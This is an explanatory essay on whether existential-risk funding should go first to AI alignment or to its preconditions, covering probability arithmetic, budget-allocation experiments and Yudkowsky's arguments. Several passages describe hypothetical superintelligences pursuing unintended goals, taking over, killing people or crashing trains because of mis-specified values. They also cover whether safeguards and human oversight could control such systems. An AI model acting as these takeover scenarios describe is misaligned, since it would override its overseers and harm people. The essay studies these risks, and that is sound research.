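# Whether to put AI alignment first or secure its preconditions first when reducing existential risk

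## What has to go right, and what it means to put one thing first

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The usual examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence. People who want to reduce existential risk have limited money and working years, and they disagree about where to begin. Some would begin with AI alignment, roughly the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, because they think it is most likely to go wrong. Others would begin with the conditions that alignment work depends on, such as a surviving civilisation and enough time to do the research.

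### Existential risk and alignment

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A conventional world war, or a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, would be horrible but would fall outside this definition, because humanity could recover. Some disasters would meet it even if people survived. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) gives the examples of a nuclear war or pandemic whose survivors live at subsistence level and never rebuild an advanced civilisation, and an oppressive regime that takes permanent control of the whole world.

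Alignment means making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, including when the systems are more capable than people. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) treats alignment as a relation, in which a system is aligned to some party if it pursues the objectives that party intends. The hard case is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Bostrom gives the example of a superintelligent machine that follows an instruction to solve a mathematical problem in a way nobody intended. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator and kills the person who asked.

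The word also has looser uses. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, found three in the research literature: AI that does its tasks reliably, AI that has good effects on society, and AI that does not try to take over. Progress in one sense can be a setback in another. A model that makes fewer factual mistakes is more reliable, but if it has objectives of its own, knowing the facts better may also help it hide those objectives. Arguments about existential risk mostly concern the takeover sense.

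Solving alignment would not remove all existential risk from AI, because an aligned system pursues what its developers intend, and they might intend to rule everybody else forever. Alignment is also not strictly the only way to avoid disaster from AI. As Uuk and colleagues point out, developers might keep a misaligned system under control with enough safeguards. People who call alignment a requirement usually assume that such safeguards will not control a superintelligence, or not for long.

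### A chain of requirements

Several things have to go right, then, and it helps to put numbers on them, even invented ones. Suppose a good long-run future requires that developers solve alignment (50% likely), that no war or pandemic ends civilisation (90%), and that nobody seizes permanent control of the world (80%). Each of these is a requirement, meaning a condition that must hold for the long-run outcome to be good. The percentages are survival probabilities: the chance of getting through one given risk without an existential catastrophe. The chance of getting through all of them is

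0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.36.

No requirement in the list has worse than even odds, and yet the good outcome fails nearly two times in three.

The more threats a civilisation faces, the lower its chance of surviving them all. *Universal Doomsday* (2013) calculates this chance for a civilisation that faces N independent threats and starts out knowing nothing about any of them, so that every survival rate between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. The average chance of surviving each threat is then one half, and the chance of surviving all N is 1/2^N, or one in sixteen for four threats. We know more than that about nuclear weapons and asteroids, so the result isn't a forecast, but it shows how fast the chance shrinks as threats are added.

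Multiplying the figures like this assumes that the requirements are independent, and often they are not. In that case, the second figure has to be the chance that civilisation survives *given* that developers solve alignment, and each later figure has to be conditional on all the requirements before it. One reason for dependence is risk factors, which raise the chance of many catastrophes without being catastrophes themselves. The standard example is hostility between great powers, which makes nuclear war more likely and may also push AI developers to hurry.

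### Two meanings of "lowest probability"

One could sum up the alignment-first view as "work on whatever has the lowest probability and the highest impact", but anyone who has taken a risk-management course will misunderstand that summary.

In risk management, a low-probability, high-impact event is an unlikely disaster with enormous consequences. An asteroid strike is the classic case, and Bostrom calls a species-destroying one "an extremely rare occurrence". *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes a problem with estimating the probability of such events. Suppose a calculation puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is one chance in a thousand that the calculation contains a mistake. The chance of a mistake is so much larger than the calculated risk that the one-in-a-billion figure is of little use.

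The alignment-first view is about a low probability of *success*. Its supporters think that humanity will probably fail to align superintelligence, and that failure would be ruinous. On this view, the chance of solving alignment is low (how low is in dispute), whereas the chance of getting through the century without a species-destroying asteroid is close to 100%. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths also use "lowest probability" to refer to the chance of success. They asked experimental participants to divide a fixed budget among several existential risks, and found that they gave too little to "the risks with lowest probability of survival". From here on, "the least likely requirement" means the requirement with the lowest chance of holding.

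### Least likely requirement, bottleneck and critical path

People who favour working on alignment first may call alignment the requirement least likely to be met, call it the bottleneck, or say it is on the critical path. These are different claims, as a town's plan to open a vaccination clinic can show. All the work can start on the same day except the cold store, which can't be started until the building is finished.

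| Task | Time needed | Chance of success | Vaccinations per day it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win a licence | 1 month | 40% | no limit |
| Put up the building | 9 months | 95% | 200 |
| Install the cold store | 2 months | 98% | 150 |
| Hire a team of nurses | 3 months | 90% | 60 |

The licence is the requirement least likely to be met. If the town improves its application and raises the chance of approval from 40% to 60%, the chance that the clinic opens goes up from about 34% to about 50%.

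The nurses are the bottleneck, the factor that currently limits the whole system, so improving other factors achieves little. A bigger cold store would not get one more person vaccinated. The idea comes from manufacturing, where the management writer Eli Goldratt built a theory around it. *Theory of constraints* (Blackstone, 2001) quotes Goldratt's definition of a constraint, "Anything that limits the performance of a system relative to its goal", and illustrates it with a factory that can make 10 widgets an hour when customers want only 8. Money spent on a more efficient production line would be wasted. Fixing one bottleneck often exposes another. In this example, the firm hires a salesperson, demand rises to 12, and the slowest machine on the line becomes the new limit.

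The building and the cold store make up the critical path, the longest chain of dependent tasks in a project, which sets its earliest finishing date. Together they take eleven months, so the clinic cannot open sooner. The critical path method finds this chain in projects too large to take in at a glance. Kelley and Walker (1959), in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*, developed it for construction work at the chemical company DuPont. A planner lists every job, how long it takes and which jobs it has to wait for. Working forwards from the start gives the earliest time each job could begin, and working backwards from the finish gives the latest time it could end without delaying the project. Hiring nurses takes three months and could begin on the first day and end as late as month eleven, so it has eight spare months, called "float". A job with no float is critical, and any delay to it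 delays the whole project by the same amount. Kelley and Walker first called the chain of critical jobs the "main chain". According to Kelley, Walker and Sayer (1989), in *The origins of CPM*, the term "critical path" came from the people behind PERT, a rival scheduling method.

Which task the town should put first depends on whether it most wants the clinic to open at all, to open soon, or to treat many people. Failing to get the licence could stop the clinic from opening, yet the licence has ten months of float. The *Schedule Assessment Guide* from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, warns that an important activity is not necessarily a critical one, and that even mundane work such as staff training can be on the critical path. The critical path can also change. If the licensing board took a year to decide, the licence would set the opening date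 too. GAO's *Critical Path Management* adds that when durations are uncertain, the chain of tasks most likely to delay a project may not be the longest chain on the planned schedule.

The arithmetic differs in each case. Probabilities multiply, so improving any requirement helps somewhat. A production line is only as fast as its slowest stage, so improving any other stage does nothing. Durations add up along a chain of tasks, and the longest chain sets the total time. Evidence that alignment is unlikely to succeed is therefore not enough to call it a "bottleneck", because that word suggests that work on pandemics is wasted. Calling alignment the critical path also needs its own evidence, about how long the research takes and what it has to wait for.

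What counts as a bottleneck also depends on the goal. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) describes how AI developers now use AI agents for most of the work of building new AI. Anthropic reports that sessions of its model Claude are idle around 80% of the time, waiting for human input. The humans are a bottleneck that the company should remove if the goal is faster AI research, but they are a safeguard if the goal is to keep AI under human control.

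### The three kinds of precondition

The preconditions of alignment work are the requirements that have to hold before or during it for the work to be possible or to matter. A dictatorship that took over the world a century after somebody solved alignment would violate a requirement for a good future, but not a precondition of alignment work.

The most obvious precondition is that civilisation survives. A war that destroyed power grids and universities would stop alignment research even if most people lived through it. Alignment researchers can do nothing directly about this danger. It is part of the background risk, which is the existential risk from every source other than the one being worked on.

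Researchers also need enough time to finish their work before somebody builds a superintelligence, but waiting longer prolongs exposure to other risks. A state risk accumulates for as long as the world stays in a certain condition, such as having large nuclear arsenals. A transition risk, which some writers call a step risk, comes from passing through a change once, such as the arrival of superintelligence. Ten more years of research before superintelligence arrives might reduce the transition risk, but the state risk from nuclear arsenals would keep accumulating during those years.

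Finally, institutions have to be able to act on what researchers learn, because a safety method protects no one unless companies use it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a statement with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, concludes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. It adds that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to adopt them. There is already a gap, then, between what developers know how to do and what they do, although those incidents were far smaller than an existential catastrophe. Companies might take more care with larger dangers, or commercial pressures might again lead them to leave safety methods unused.

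Preconditions should come first only if they are shaky and if money and work can improve them. It isn't enough to show that research depends on them, for example, that people must be alive to do it. The vaccination clinic depends on electricity, but if the town's supply hardly ever fails, nobody would spend the next spare pound on it.

### The next unit of effort

The question is where the next unit of money or work should go, not which problem is biggest. Bostrom made part of this point in 2002 when he wrote that, other things equal, a risk is more serious if it is substantially probable and if human action can change that probability significantly. Here, addressability means this second property, or how much a given amount of money or work raises the probability of surviving one risk.

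Suppose risk A has a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe and risk B has a 5% chance. Another $10 million would raise the chance of surviving A by 0.01 percentage points, because nobody has good ideas for reducing it, and the chance of surviving B by 0.1 points. The chance of surviving both is initially 57% (0.6 × 0.95). Spending the money on A adds roughly 0.01 points to that figure, and spending it on B adds 0.06. The money therefore does about six times as much good when spent on B, even though A is eight times as large a risk.

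The marginal return is the benefit of one more unit of a resource, as distinct from the average benefit of all the units so far. It can fall far below the average when the first researchers in a field take the best projects and leave little for the thousandth, or rise above it when a field is so new that each extra researcher makes the others more productive. When Elga presented the budget experiment on an online forum, one commenter argued that if every risk is small and returns do not diminish, all the money should go wherever it reduces risk most per unit of cost. If the risks are large, the best allocation also depends on the baseline survival probabilities.

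Putting alignment first, in this sense, means claiming that the next unit of resources does more good there than anywhere else. Someone can hold that view and also think that, after alignment has received another thousand units, the next one should go to work on pandemics.

Pistillo and colleagues report that leading AI companies expect to hand over all AI research and development to AI agents in 2027 or 2028, although none of them has a clear method for training models that reliably do what developers intend. If the companies are right about the date, anyone who plans to secure the preconditions before working on alignment has about two years at most before AI agents are running the research.

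## Why the least likely requirement can deserve the most effort

The argument for starting with the least likely requirement rests mostly on multiplying probabilities. Suppose a good future requires only that developers solve alignment and that no pandemic ends civilisation. Suppose also that these two outcomes are independent. If s₁ is the chance of solving alignment and s₂ is the chance of avoiding such a pandemic, the chance of both is s₁ × s₂.

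A funder can afford one project, which would raise either probability by the same small amount, x. If the project goes to alignment, the overall chance becomes

(s₁ + x) × s₂ = s₁s₂ + x·s₂,

which is a gain of x·s₂. If it goes to pandemics, the gain is x·s₁. The value of work on alignment therefore depends on the chance of escaping pandemics, and the value of work on pandemics depends on the chance of solving alignment. When alignment is the less likely of the two, s₂ is larger than s₁, and the same improvement is worth more on alignment by the ratio s₂/s₁.

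Meeting one requirement helps only if the other is met too. If the chance of solving alignment is 20% and the chance of avoiding a civilisation-ending pandemic is 80%, then a project that solves alignment does no good one time in five, because a pandemic ends civilisation anyway, while a project that prevents a pandemic does no good four times in five, because misaligned AI does. Raising the chance of solving alignment by one percentage point therefore improves the odds of survival four times as much as raising the chance of avoiding a pandemic by the same amount.

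The same is true of longer lists, because an extra percentage point on any requirement raises the chance of a good future by the product of the other requirements' probabilities. In the invented figures from earlier, alignment has a 50% chance, avoiding a civilisation-ending war or pandemic has a 90% chance, and avoiding a permanent seizure of power has an 80% chance. One more point on alignment therefore adds 0.72 points to the chance of a good future (0.9 × 0.8). One more point on preventing a seizure of power adds 0.45, and one more on preventing war and pandemics adds 0.40.

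The proportion by which a factor grows determines how much the product grows, since doubling any factor doubles the product. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) gives an example in which humanity faces two catastrophes, with a 4% chance of surviving one and a 40% chance of surviving the other. Raising the 4% to 9% increases the overall chance of survival from 1.6% to 3.6%, while raising the 40% to 80%, a much larger absolute gain, increases it only to 3.2%.

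Adding another independent requirement makes work on the existing ones less valuable but doesn't change their ranking. If a fourth requirement had a 10% chance of holding, all three of the gains above would shrink to a tenth of their size, and alignment would still lead by the same ratio. The same applies to a programme that could eliminate a 1% risk of extinction from pandemics. If AI posed no danger, the programme would raise humanity's chance of survival from 99% to 100%, a gain of one percentage point. If AI were 99% likely to kill everyone, it would raise the chance from 0.99% to 1%, a gain of a hundredth of a point. A high estimate of the other risks therefore makes work on a smaller risk less valuable. People usually treat a high estimate of existential risk as a reason to work on existential risk in general, but it can be a reason only to work on the largest one.

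### How large the advantage is

The multiplication argument is correct, but for many plausible numbers it doesn't give the least likely requirement much of an advantage. In an online forum discussion of the paper, Elga worked out an example with a 90% probability of surviving one risk and 99% for the other. A small improvement on the first risk is worth 10% more than the same improvement on the second. If the 90% is lowered to 80%, it is worth about 24% more. The table extends the calculation to lower survival probabilities, with pandemics held at 99%.

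| Chance of solving alignment | Value of a percentage point on alignment, compared with one on pandemics |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 times |
| 80% | 1.24 times |
| 50% | 1.98 times |
| 20% | 4.95 times |
| 10% | 9.9 times |

Elga was replying to Vasco Grilo, the commenter who wanted all the money to go wherever it reduces risk most per unit of cost. Grilo showed that if the two risks are r₁ and r₂, cutting r₁ by a small amount d raises the chance of surviving both by (1 − r₂) × d. When both risks are at most 10%, the gain is between 0.9d and d, so it is roughly the same whichever risk the money goes to. Elga agreed that the difference is modest when survival probabilities are above 90%, and noted that the philosopher Toby Ord makes the same observation about very small risks in Appendix D of *The Precipice* (2020).

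The advantage is also limited, because no probability exceeds 100%. A percentage point gained on a requirement with probability s₁ is worth at most 1/s₁ times a point gained on any other. If someone gives alignment a 50% chance, a point there is worth at most twice a point elsewhere, and if they give it 90%, at most about 1.1 times. The multiplication alone therefore gives alignment a large advantage only for people who are very pessimistic about it.

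The product argument compares equal reductions in risk, whereas the usual approach compares the risks' total sizes. *A critique of The Precipice*, which criticizes Ord's chapter on comparing risks, gives an example in which the probability of extinction is 1 in 6 from AI and 1 in 100,000 from an asteroid. With those figures, eliminating the AI risk is at least 17,000 times as valuable as eliminating the asteroid risk. But by the product argument, reducing the AI risk by 0.001 percentage points is worth only about 1.2 times as much as reducing the asteroid risk by the same amount.

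Both figures are right, but they measure different things. The 17,000 compares removing each risk entirely, and there is far more AI risk to remove. The 1.2 compares removing the same number of percentage points from each. Which comparison is useful depends on how much risk a given amount of money removes. If a million pounds removes the same number of percentage points from either risk, the baseline hardly matters. If it removes the same *fraction* of either risk, say a thousandth, spending it on the larger risk achieves far more, because a thousandth of one in six is much more than a thousandth of one in 100,000. People who say that the biggest risk obviously deserves the most work may be assuming this second case, but that assumption about how easily each risk can be reduced needs its own evidence.

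### Survival probability divided by addressability

Elga and colleagues combined addressability with the product argument in a single rule. The next unit of money should go to the risk with the lowest s/a, where s is the probability of surviving the risk and a is its addressability, the number of percentage points that one unit of money adds to s. They call this ratio the risk's "complacency" because we can be more relaxed about a risk when the ratio is high.

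The rule follows from the point about proportions. If one unit of money raises a survival probability from s to s + a, that probability increases by the fraction a/s, and the whole product rises by the same fraction. The money therefore does the most good where a/s is highest, or equivalently where s/a is lowest. The ratio s/a measures how much it costs to raise a survival probability by a given fraction of itself.

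In the earlier example, risk A has a 60% survival probability, which $10 million would raise by 0.01 percentage points, and risk B has a 95% survival probability, which $10 million would raise by 0.1 points. Raising A's probability by 1% of its current value, or 0.6 points, would cost $600 million. The same proportional increase for B, 0.95 points, would cost $95 million. B therefore takes priority by a factor of about six, as before.

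The rule also shows when the least likely requirement should not come first. If the chance of surviving the arrival of superintelligence is 0.2 and the chance of surviving pandemics is 0.8, AI has the lower s/a, and so comes first, unless pandemics are more than four times as addressable. If a million pounds would add three times as many percentage points to the chance of surviving pandemics as to the chance of surviving superintelligence, AI still comes first. If it would add five times as many, pandemics come first.

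Problems may differ in tractability, the more common word for addressability, by a factor of a hundred or a thousand. If these two differ by that much, a factor of four in their survival probabilities will barely affect the answer. *A critique of The Precipice* finds the book's mathematical treatment of combined risks "very solid" but objects that Ord spends a good part of the book estimating how probable each risk is and hardly any of it on how tractable each one is. Ord's rule for risks that are equally tractable, or when nobody knows which is more so, is that the world as a whole should fund each in proportion to its contribution to the total risk. According to the critique, the source of that rule states it as a conjecture.

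The critique also questions whether ignorance is the right starting point. It argues that biologists understand how pandemics work and that most of what remains is engineering and regulation, whereas nobody has a precise account of how an AI catastrophe would unfold. It concludes that AI risk is perhaps less tractable in expectation. I don't think this follows from uncertainty alone, because a poorly understood field might also have easy discoveries left in it. But the critique's complaint about the missing estimates is fair, and it applies to anyone who concludes that alignment should get the next pound just because it is the least likely requirement.

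### Dividing a budget

The rule for the next pound leads to a rule for a whole budget. Spending an amount v on a risk raises its survival probability from s to s + a·v, so its ratio rises from s/a to s/a + v. The funder therefore starts with the risk that has the lowest ratio and funds it until its ratio equals the next lowest. Each unit of money raises either ratio by the same amount, so the funder then splits the money equally between the two until their ratios reach the third lowest.

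Elga and colleagues proved that this gives the only optimal allocation, and they wrote it as a formula. If T is the budget, k is the number of risks that get any money, cᵢ is the ratio for risk i and c̄ is the average ratio of those k risks, then the amount for risk i is

vᵢ = T/k + (c̄ − cᵢ).

Each funded risk gets an equal share, increased if its ratio is below the average and reduced if it is above. To find k, the funder starts with every risk on the list. If the formula gives the risk with the highest ratio zero or less, the funder drops that risk and calculates again.

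Suppose AI has a survival probability of 0.2 and an addressability of 0.1, while nuclear war has a survival probability of 0.5 and an addressability of 0.2. The budget is 1, so an equal split would give each risk 0.5. The ratio of survival probability to addressability is 2 for AI and 2.5 for war, with an average of 2.25. AI's ratio is 0.25 below the average, so it gets 0.25 more than an equal share, or 0.75. War's ratio is 0.25 above the average, so it gets 0.25 less, or 0.25. The same allocation results from spending the first half of the budget on AI, which raises its ratio to 2.5, and then splitting the remaining half equally between the two risks.

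| Money for AI | Money for war | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10% |
| 0 | 1 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 15% |
| 1 | 0 | 15% |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 15.125% |

In this example, the best allocation gives AI three-quarters of the money, even though war is twice as addressable. A funder who looked only at percentage points per pound would spend everything on war and get the worst result of the four allocations. Splitting the money evenly and spending it all on AI both come within about an eighth of a percentage point of the best result, so a funder with these numbers should worry more about spending everything on the wrong risk than about getting the proportions exactly right.

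The best split also depends on the size of the budget, so two funders who agree on every probability could still divide their money differently. A funder with a budget of 0.5 or less should spend all of it on AI, but with a budget of 2, AI's share would fall to 62.5%.

The result assumes that the risks are independent and that returns are linear, so that the last pound spent on a risk raises the probability of survival as much as the first. Elga and colleagues call linear returns unrealistic in most real situations, but say their method can handle diminishing returns with some extra complexity. The result also assumes that the budget is too small to eliminate any risk completely, and that the funder cares only about whether humanity survives all the risks. A pandemic that killed a billion people without threatening civilisation would count for nothing in the formula, though most people would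 pay a great deal to prevent it.

### How people divide a budget

To find out whether people reason this way, Elga and colleagues asked participants to imagine running an organisation devoted to reducing existential risk, with $100 million to divide among three independent risks. Participants saw the probability of each disaster and how much that probability would fall if the whole budget went to preventing it. Their goal was to minimise the chance that at least one of the three disasters would happen, and they had to explain their choices in writing.

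The researchers built 120 of these tasks. They drew survival probabilities and addressabilities at random between 1% and 99%, and picked tasks whose best answers ranged from putting all the money on one risk to splitting it evenly. Each participant did six tasks. Across two experiments, with three versions of the instructions, they recruited about 3,600 people in the United States through an online platform and analysed the 2,072 who finished and passed an attention check.

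In the first experiment, which had 783 of these participants, people spread the money more evenly than they should have. Entropy, which is higher when the shares are closer to equal, averaged 0.83 for the best allocations and 1.03 for the participants' allocations. Some of that gap might come from averaging if the researchers calculated entropy from the mean allocation for each task, because two people who each put all their money on a different risk average out to an even split.

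Participants responded to addressability much better than to survival probability. When the researchers sorted the risks into six bands by survival probability, they found that participants spent too little on the lowest band, which corresponds to the least likely requirements, and too much on the next four. The researchers also fitted a simple model in which a risk's score rises with its addressability and falls with its survival probability. Participants' choices implied a weight of 2.39 on addressability and 0.97 on survival probability, while the best allocations implied 2.98 and 3.63. Participants therefore came fairly close on addressability but gave survival probability about a quarter of the weight it deserved.

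Participants' average allocations correlated at 0.84 with a simple model that treats survival probability and addressability as separate considerations, without taking their ratio, and at 0.74 with the optimal rule. Participants weren't just adding the three survival probabilities when they should have multiplied them, because someone maximising the sum would put all the money on the most addressable risk, which didn't match what participants did.

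Making the arithmetic easier didn't help. In the second experiment, 797 participants saw the same tasks described as chances of *avoiding* each disaster. Another 492 also saw the factor by which the full budget would multiply each chance, which is all the information needed to apply the optimal rule. The weight on survival probability was even lower than in the first experiment, at 0.34 for the group without the factor and 0.40 for the group with it. The factor also seems to have confused people, since 59% of those who saw it failed the attention check, compared with about 34% in the other versions.

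One test behind the claim that wording made no difference is uninformative. It found the same average share per risk in every version, which was guaranteed because three shares that add up to 100% always average a third. Allocations in the reworded versions correlated with the original ones at 0.83 and 0.90, which is better evidence that people divided the money in much the same way each time.

The participants were members of the public answering hypothetical questions, often about very high risks. In a task the paper uses as an example, the three disasters had probabilities of 98%, 91% and 57%, which leaves humanity less than one chance in a thousand of surviving. When risks are this high, survival probabilities should influence the allocation very strongly. If the real risks are all below 10%, ignoring baseline survival would be a much smaller mistake.

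### How people choose which link to strengthen

An earlier paper, *The Worst-First Heuristic* (Lewis, Feiler and Adner, 2022), found nearly the reverse. It studied what people do when success requires two independent events, one less likely (the "weaker link") than the other (the "stronger link"). Across nine experiments with 3,653 participants, people put too much weight on the weaker link.

Suppose the weaker link has a 20% chance of success and the stronger link 40%, so the overall chance is 8%. Raising the weaker link by 15 percentage points or the stronger link by 30 would bring the overall chance to 14%. Most attentive participants preferred the 15-point increase, although Lewis and colleagues had expected people to choose the 30-point increase because the number is bigger.

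In their first study, 252 people decided whether to do some dull typing for a better chance of winning a small bonus. The researchers matched the decisions in pairs that differed only in which link the typing improved, with practically the same prize, amount of typing and improvement in the overall chance. People agreed to type 59% of the time when it improved the weaker link and 49% of the time when it improved the stronger one.

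That might be a harmless way to break a tie, so the second study made the stronger link the better choice. It added one to four percentage points to that link's improvement for the same amount of typing. Participants still chose it less often, by 5 to 9 percentage points. In the third study, the screen showed the effect on the overall chance of winning, so participants did not have to multiply probabilities. The preference for the weaker link shrank to about 5 percentage points.

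In another study, people had to accept a cut to one of the two chances, and 59% chose to cut the higher one, although either cut would have done equal damage. A further study used a story about a self-driving car that needed both sensors and navigation software, and described the odds in words such as "pretty unlikely". Of the 67 managers who took part, 87% chose to help the weaker team. The sample was small because the researchers stopped collecting data early, when the result was already clear.

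Lewis and colleagues think that the weaker link stands out as the biggest obstacle, and that people then judge every option by how it affects that obstacle. Their fourth study, with 840 participants, supports this. Half of the participants chose which link to improve, for instance from 20% to 28% or from 40% to 56%. The other half chose between two complete lotteries with the same final chances, 28% and 40% in one and 20% and 56% in the other. Of those choosing an improvement, 64% favoured the weaker link, while those choosing a lottery split 50–50. The bias appeared only when the question drew attention to the weaker link.

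In Tuck School of Business' *Why Managers May Forgo Small Wins*, Feiler says people are generally right to value a one-point increase more on the weaker link, but that they "use that logic like a sledgehammer". They roughly understand the product argument, and they apply it even when the improvement on the stronger link is large enough to make up for each point being worth less.

However, the researchers excluded many participants from the analysis. The second study aimed to recruit 600 people and ended up with 248, after the researchers removed those who failed comprehension questions or answered fastest. Those excluded often leaned slightly towards the stronger link, perhaps because they just picked the larger number. When everyone who failed these checks was included, the bias towards the weaker link was still statistically significant in all nine studies except the second and third.

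### Why the experiments disagree

The two papers' lessons for existential risk conflict. Elga and colleagues warn that people will neglect the risks humanity is least likely to survive. Lewis and colleagues warn that policymakers may fixate on the most severe threat and neglect others that are easier to reduce. Applied to AI, Elga and colleagues' result suggests that someone who thinks alignment will probably fail is likely to give it too little effort, while Lewis and colleagues' result suggests that the same person is likely to give it too much.

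The experiments differed in many ways at once.

| | Elga and colleagues | Lewis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Things that must go right | Three | Two |
| Participant's task | Divide a budget | Choose an improvement or a cut, or decide whether to work for an improvement |
| Sizes of the improvements | Varied widely | Matched to have equal or nearly equal overall effects |
| Stakes | Hypothetical | Small cash bonuses in most studies |
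| Typical error | Too little for the lowest survival probabilities | Too much for the weaker link |

I think the most promising explanation is that people like to even things out, and what they can even out depends on whether they are dividing a budget or choosing a single improvement. Someone with a budget can give each risk a similar amount of money, which underfunds whichever risk should get the most. Someone choosing a single improvement can instead bring the two *probabilities* closer together by raising the lower one. The same habit would then produce opposite errors. Lewis and colleagues considered a taste for balanced probabilities and thought it unlikely to fully explain the bias, because the bias vanished when people chose between complete lotteries. They did not rule out that it contributes. Splitting money evenly also can't explain everything in the budget experiments, because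 people adjusted their spending quite well to addressability but badly to survival probability.

The difficulty of the budget task may also matter. Participants had to consider three risks and six numbers, and one shortcut is to look for the largest reduction on offer. Inattentive participants in the lottery studies seem to have done something similar. If the budget task led even careful people to take that shortcut, they would follow addressability and overlook survival probability. There is some evidence against this explanation. Participants who saw the multiplying factor had to pass a check that most of their group failed, so those who remained were presumably among the more careful, yet they still gave survival probability very little weight.

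Another possible explanation is the range of probabilities. In the first three lottery studies, the weaker link started between 10% and 30%, whereas survival probabilities in the budget tasks went down to 1%. A percentage point is worth ten times as much when added to a 1% chance as when added to a 10% chance. People who have a rough sense that low probabilities deserve extra help could therefore give too much at 20% and far too little at 2%. That would fit the budget data, in which people underspent only in the lowest probability band.

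The researchers partly tested only one difference, the wording. The first budget experiment described chances of disaster, while the lottery studies described chances of success. In their second experiment, Elga and colleagues switched to chances of avoiding disaster and got the same pattern. The other explanations are untested. Neither team gave the same pairs of risks to two groups and asked one to divide a budget and the other to pick a single project, which would test whether the form of the task is responsible. Neither team varied only the stakes, from hypothetical to real, or only the number of risks, from two to three.

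Until somebody does, neither result can show that a particular funder is giving alignment too much or too little. The experimenters also gave participants the probabilities and addressabilities, but real funders have to estimate both. A tenfold error in those estimates may matter more than a bias in how funders weigh them.

Elga and colleagues suggest that decision-makers compare complete budgets, each labelled with its estimated reduction in overall existential risk, instead of comparing projects one at a time. The lottery studies offer some support for this. Showing people the overall chance beside a single improvement did not remove a bias, but asking them to choose between complete lotteries did. A foundation could draw up three or four ways to spend its whole budget, estimate how far each would reduce the overall risk, and choose among those totals without first asking which risk is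 the worst.

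## The case for putting alignment first

The product argument gives alignment a large advantage only if developers will probably fail at it. People who put alignment first think failure is likely. They also expect an aligned superintelligence to deal with most of the remaining risks. They think some alignment research will take decades no matter how many people work on it, and that too few people have started.

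### Why alignment might fail by default

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out much of the case in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence able to rearrange matter on a huge scale would kill everyone unless its goals took account of what happened to people. It could do so without hating anyone, because "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

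Supporters of the alignment-first view think the right goals are unlikely to turn up by luck, because only a tiny fraction of possible goals would lead a superintelligence to make a world that people want to live in. Similarly, only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange a Toyota Corolla's atoms would give a working car (Yudkowsky 2006, draft). Developers therefore have to aim for the right goals, and they could miss in two ways. The system might not work the way they think it does, which Yudkowsky calls technical failure. Or it might work as planned, but the plan turns out to be bad for humanity, which he calls philosophical failure.

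Goals that are nearly right might still be disastrous. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI that controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach.

| What the trains do | Value to people | Value to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight on | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
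| Both turn, and crash | 0 | 1.0 |

The AI agrees with people about three of the four outcomes, but if it is powerful enough to get whatever it values most, it will crash the trains. Cross and colleagues proved that when people consider no outcome perfect, one wrong value can lead to such a disaster, because the AI might score the worst outcome highest. A junction with twenty switches has about a million settings, and the developers would have to get the AI's values right for every one. In a second version of the model, with a continuous range of outcomes, an AI with catastrophic values can pass any test of this kind, however strict.

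One objection is that these proofs show only that bad values can slip through, not that they are likely to. If one of the AI's four values, chosen at random, were replaced with a random number between 0 and 1, the crash would rank highest only one time in forty.

Random errors get more dangerous as the number of outcomes grows. Suppose there are a million outcomes, the best is worth 0.9 to people, and the AI assigns random values between 0 and 1 to 1% of them. About a thousand of those 10,000 values will be higher than 0.9. The AI picks the outcome with the highest value, so it will almost certainly pick one it has misjudged. People then get what amounts to a random outcome, which is very bad if good worlds are rare.

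It's an open question whether training leaves errors like these, and whether real systems would push so hard towards a single best outcome. Cross and colleagues suggest building systems that don't push so hard, such as "quantilizers", which choose from the top few per cent of options instead of always taking the best one.

Yudkowsky is also pessimistic because there may be only one chance to get alignment right. In his 2008 chapter, he predicts that AI will probably become much more intelligent in a sharp jump, and that the first system past some threshold could then wipe out humanity or prevent anyone from building a rival. Someone would have to align that system on the first attempt, before a less careful group built one. By contrast, humanity has survived close calls with nuclear weapons, such as the Cuban missile crisis, and has been able to learn from them.

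If AI improves gradually, developers can learn from their failures here too. Yudkowsky replies that it is still better to prepare for a sharp jump, because a bridge built for trucks will also carry cars, but one built for cars may collapse under a truck. This is a good reason to prepare for a sharp jump, but it isn't evidence that one is likely, and the product argument depends on that probability.

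### Aligned AI as protection against everything else

Even someone with moderate hopes for alignment might put it first because of what an aligned superintelligence could do. Yudkowsky's chapter compares AI with molecular nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom and might build terrible weapons. He thinks AI would help us deal with nanotechnology, but not the other way around. Nanotechnology might provide enormous computers, which would make it easier to create an AI but no easier to give it good goals. He would therefore "greatly prefer" that Friendly AI, his name for AI with goals that are good for people, come first. He also expects success with Friendly AI to help solve nearly any other problem.

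The asymmetry doesn't hold for every technology. Yudkowsky concedes that a way of making people more intelligent would make Friendly AI easier and help with other dangers, but he doubts that it would be safer or easier to develop than Friendly AI.

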